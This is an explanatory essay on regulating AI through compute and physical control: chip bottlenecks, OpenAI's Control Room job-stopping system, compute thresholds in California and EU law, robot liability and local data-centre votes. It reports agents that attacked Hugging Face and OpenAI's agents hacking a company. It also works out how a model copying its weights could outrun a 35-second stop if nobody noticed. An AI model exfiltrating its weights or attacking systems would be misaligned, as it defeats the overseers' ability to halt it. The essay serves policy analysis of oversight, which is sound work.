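The supply chain for AI chips has several bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the global supply.

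A fleet of robots is also physical, but it is harder to regulate in some of these ways:

| | Chips in data centres | Weights in a file | A fleet of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable? | Yes, at large sites | Hardly | Each robot is visible, but they may be spread over thousands of homes |
| Excludable? | Mostly | Not once copies spread | Mostly |
| Quantifiable? | Yes | File size is a poor guide to ability | Easy to count, but the number says little about their skill |
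| Few suppliers? | Yes | Anyone with a copy can supply more | Many manufacturers, though some parts are scarce |

Sastry and colleagues suggest several uses for these properties. Governments could require companies to report large training runs, keep an international register of chips, or make a risky run impossible unless several parties approve it.

The paper also warns that reporting could expose private data and trade secrets, and that control over chips could concentrate power. Its proposals exclude small-scale computing, which protects ordinary users but also exempts small, specialised models that might be dangerous. The paper's 19 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which measures would be desirable.

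### "Just unplug it"

People often respond to worries about AI by saying that we can always switch it off. In August 2026, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

A developer can stop its own jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Other models monitor the jobs and can raise an alarm or pause a job. When Control Room marks a job as stopped, the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request for output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) ("OpenAI deploys 'Control Room' control system") explains that the delay occurs because the software stores permissions briefly before rechecking them. If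 Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default.

This is a better way to stop a job than unplugging the servers, because it doesn't cut power to the other jobs. But the 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitoring model triggers the stop, and noticing the problem can take much longer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been exchanging messages for days.

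The delay matters if a model is copying its weights. In 35 seconds, a 10-gigabit connection could carry about 44 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the 500-gigabyte file. Stopping the transfer then would leave only an unusable fragment. If nobody noticed for an hour, the copy would be complete, and Control Room cannot affect a copy on someone else's computer.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. Once thousands of people have downloaded such a model, deleting the original doesn't affect their copies. To stop the model completely, someone would have to find every copy, including those on home computers.

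Data centres are also spread across many countries and companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in the world. If all three shut down, the remaining 12 million or more could in principle support hundreds of runs like the one calculated above. An American court order does not directly bind a data centre abroad, so a worldwide halt would need an international agreement. OpenAI has said it will push for compatible approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

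A government that could switch AI off might still be reluctant to do so. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, airlines and messaging apps for much of a day. If hospitals and tax offices depended on one AI service, suddenly shutting it down could also hurt people. The repairman in the story "A Logic Named Joe" faced the same problem with the central store. Keeping a second model ready would help, unless both had the same fault.

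Training is easier to interrupt because customers don't depend on an unfinished model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. When Fortune (2026) reported this in August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, were still on hold.

Robots can be easier or harder to stop than a model on a server. In October 2023, a driverless car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company soon took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, which it could do because it controlled the whole fleet. A robot with its own computer could keep moving after losing its connection, but a humanoid with a two-hour battery would soon need a charger. A stolen copy of a model also needs electricity, but an ordinary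 socket may supply enough if the model is small.

### How long does a compute threshold keep its meaning?

Some laws regulate AI models according to how much compute was used to train them. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, according to TensorFeed's summary. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

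These figures are convenient because a company can work them out before anyone tests the finished model. But they are only a stand-in for what the model can do, and the relationship changes as training methods improve. If a given level of ability takes C operations today and efficiency improves g-fold a year, then after t years it takes:

C ÷ g^t

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. The table shows how many operations an ability that takes 10^26 today would need in later years, at that rate and at half that rate.

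| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A company could train an equally capable model below the EU's threshold after about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or about 25 months at the threefold rate. After three years of sixfold improvement, the 90-day run that once needed 32,000 H100s would need about 150, which would fit in one room and draw about as much power as a large supermarket. This progress therefore makes a fixed threshold outdated and training harder to detect.

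The cost of running a finished model is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The decline slows from 75-fold a year when a score is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of fivefold to tenfold a year.

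The 13-fold figure does not belong in the formula for training, because prices also depend on competition and profit margins. Using it would suggest that a tenfold gap between thresholds closes in 11 months instead of 15. The figure does mean that someone with a fixed budget can use a model far more each year, and a limit on training does not prevent this. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that agents also do better on tests when they can use more compute while working. Someone could therefore get more out of a model that was below the threshold by spending more on running it.

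In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Those models would be below California's regulatory threshold.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on checking compute, because smaller clusters that nobody monitors might soon be enough. Another contributor replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, and guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26. That guess could easily be wrong, but the point about "most" is sound. A threshold might still catch a company's strongest model while missing the rest.

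Compute remains important even if individual models need less than people thought. Companies need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for the final training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and other infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

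*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) therefore proposes regulating how a company divides all of its compute. Companies would log every job in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, and an independent auditor would check the log. Companies would also limit the share they use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and that governments should use it to agree on something more lasting.

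Such a cap would also apply to secret experiments and smaller models, which per-model thresholds miss. But it would also give companies a reason to relabel their research. According to the proposal's website, the basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but extra checks could keep the error to an estimated 6% or so. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures on how the company divides its compute.

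OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead suggested limits based partly on "pretraining loss". This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it reflects better methods. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

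### Laws for robots and laws for models

Robots fall under rules that governments first wrote for other machines. The EU requires most machinery to have an emergency stop, and will keep that requirement when its new Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers also have to assess dangers such as crushed fingers before selling a machine. These duties apply to both conveyor belts and humanoids, regardless of how much compute went into their software.

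Laws for models that run on servers are newer and focus on the developer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. These laws cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, and they apply without proof that a model could physically injure someone.

A robot that takes its instructions from a data centre can fall under both sets of rules. If it drops a pan of boiling water, the cause could be a weak motor, which is the robot maker's responsibility, or a bad plan from a model that another company trained. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new liability rules that treat software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person may therefore be able to claim against the company that trained the model as well as the robot's maker.

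Harm by a humanlike robot, the older idea of AGI, is easier to write into law than harm by a model on a server, because people know what it means for a machine to hurt someone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senate Bill 53 didn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents. The law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, which suits an accident with a robot better than a break-in at a software company. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

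Companies have also made promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to "halt further development" if a model reaches a critical level of risk before suitable safeguards exist. Fortune notes that this commitment is voluntary, although the EU now requires the largest developers to have such a policy. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law, and unlike the Preparedness Framework, it relies on legal compute thresholds.

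### Do any of these laws define AGI?

The EU's AI Act doesn't define AGI. It defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The model doesn't have to match people at those tasks, so the models behind ordinary chatbots qualify. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the Act if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but a developer can contest the presumption and the European Commission can change the threshold.

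California's law doesn't define AGI either. It combines a generality requirement with a compute threshold, and from 2027 a state agency has to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. If the legislature follows that advice, the threshold might not become as outdated as the table above suggests.

The closest thing to a definition of AGI in Congress is probably in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It describes "artificial superintelligence" partly as AI that lets a device or software match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, which many researchers would call AGI. Software can meet this description without a body. But companies' duties under the bill depend on a threshold of 10^26 operations, so nobody would have to prove that a system was superintelligent before regulating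 it.

In December 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three newer federal proposals that would have the government evaluate advanced models and let it block dangerous ones. None had become law by then.

Leaving AGI out of the law makes practical sense. Even OpenAI and Microsoft eventually dropped the AGI clause from their contract. A regulator relying on the same clause might still be arguing in court over whether one model qualified as AGI when the next was released. Compute and revenue are cruder measures, but they can be audited.

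### Data centres as neighbours

Data centres also give AI a physical presence that people can see and object to. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Capital B, an American news site, reported that opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Someone could object to a large industrial building on these grounds without having any opinion about AGI, so the votes are weak evidence of public support for regulating what AI does.

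An AI system that runs in data centres is in one way less hidden than people imagine, because it needs land, power lines and planning permission. Local voters can refuse some of these, but that only stops the company from building there. The company may build in the next county or another country instead, and residents will still be able to use the model on their phones.
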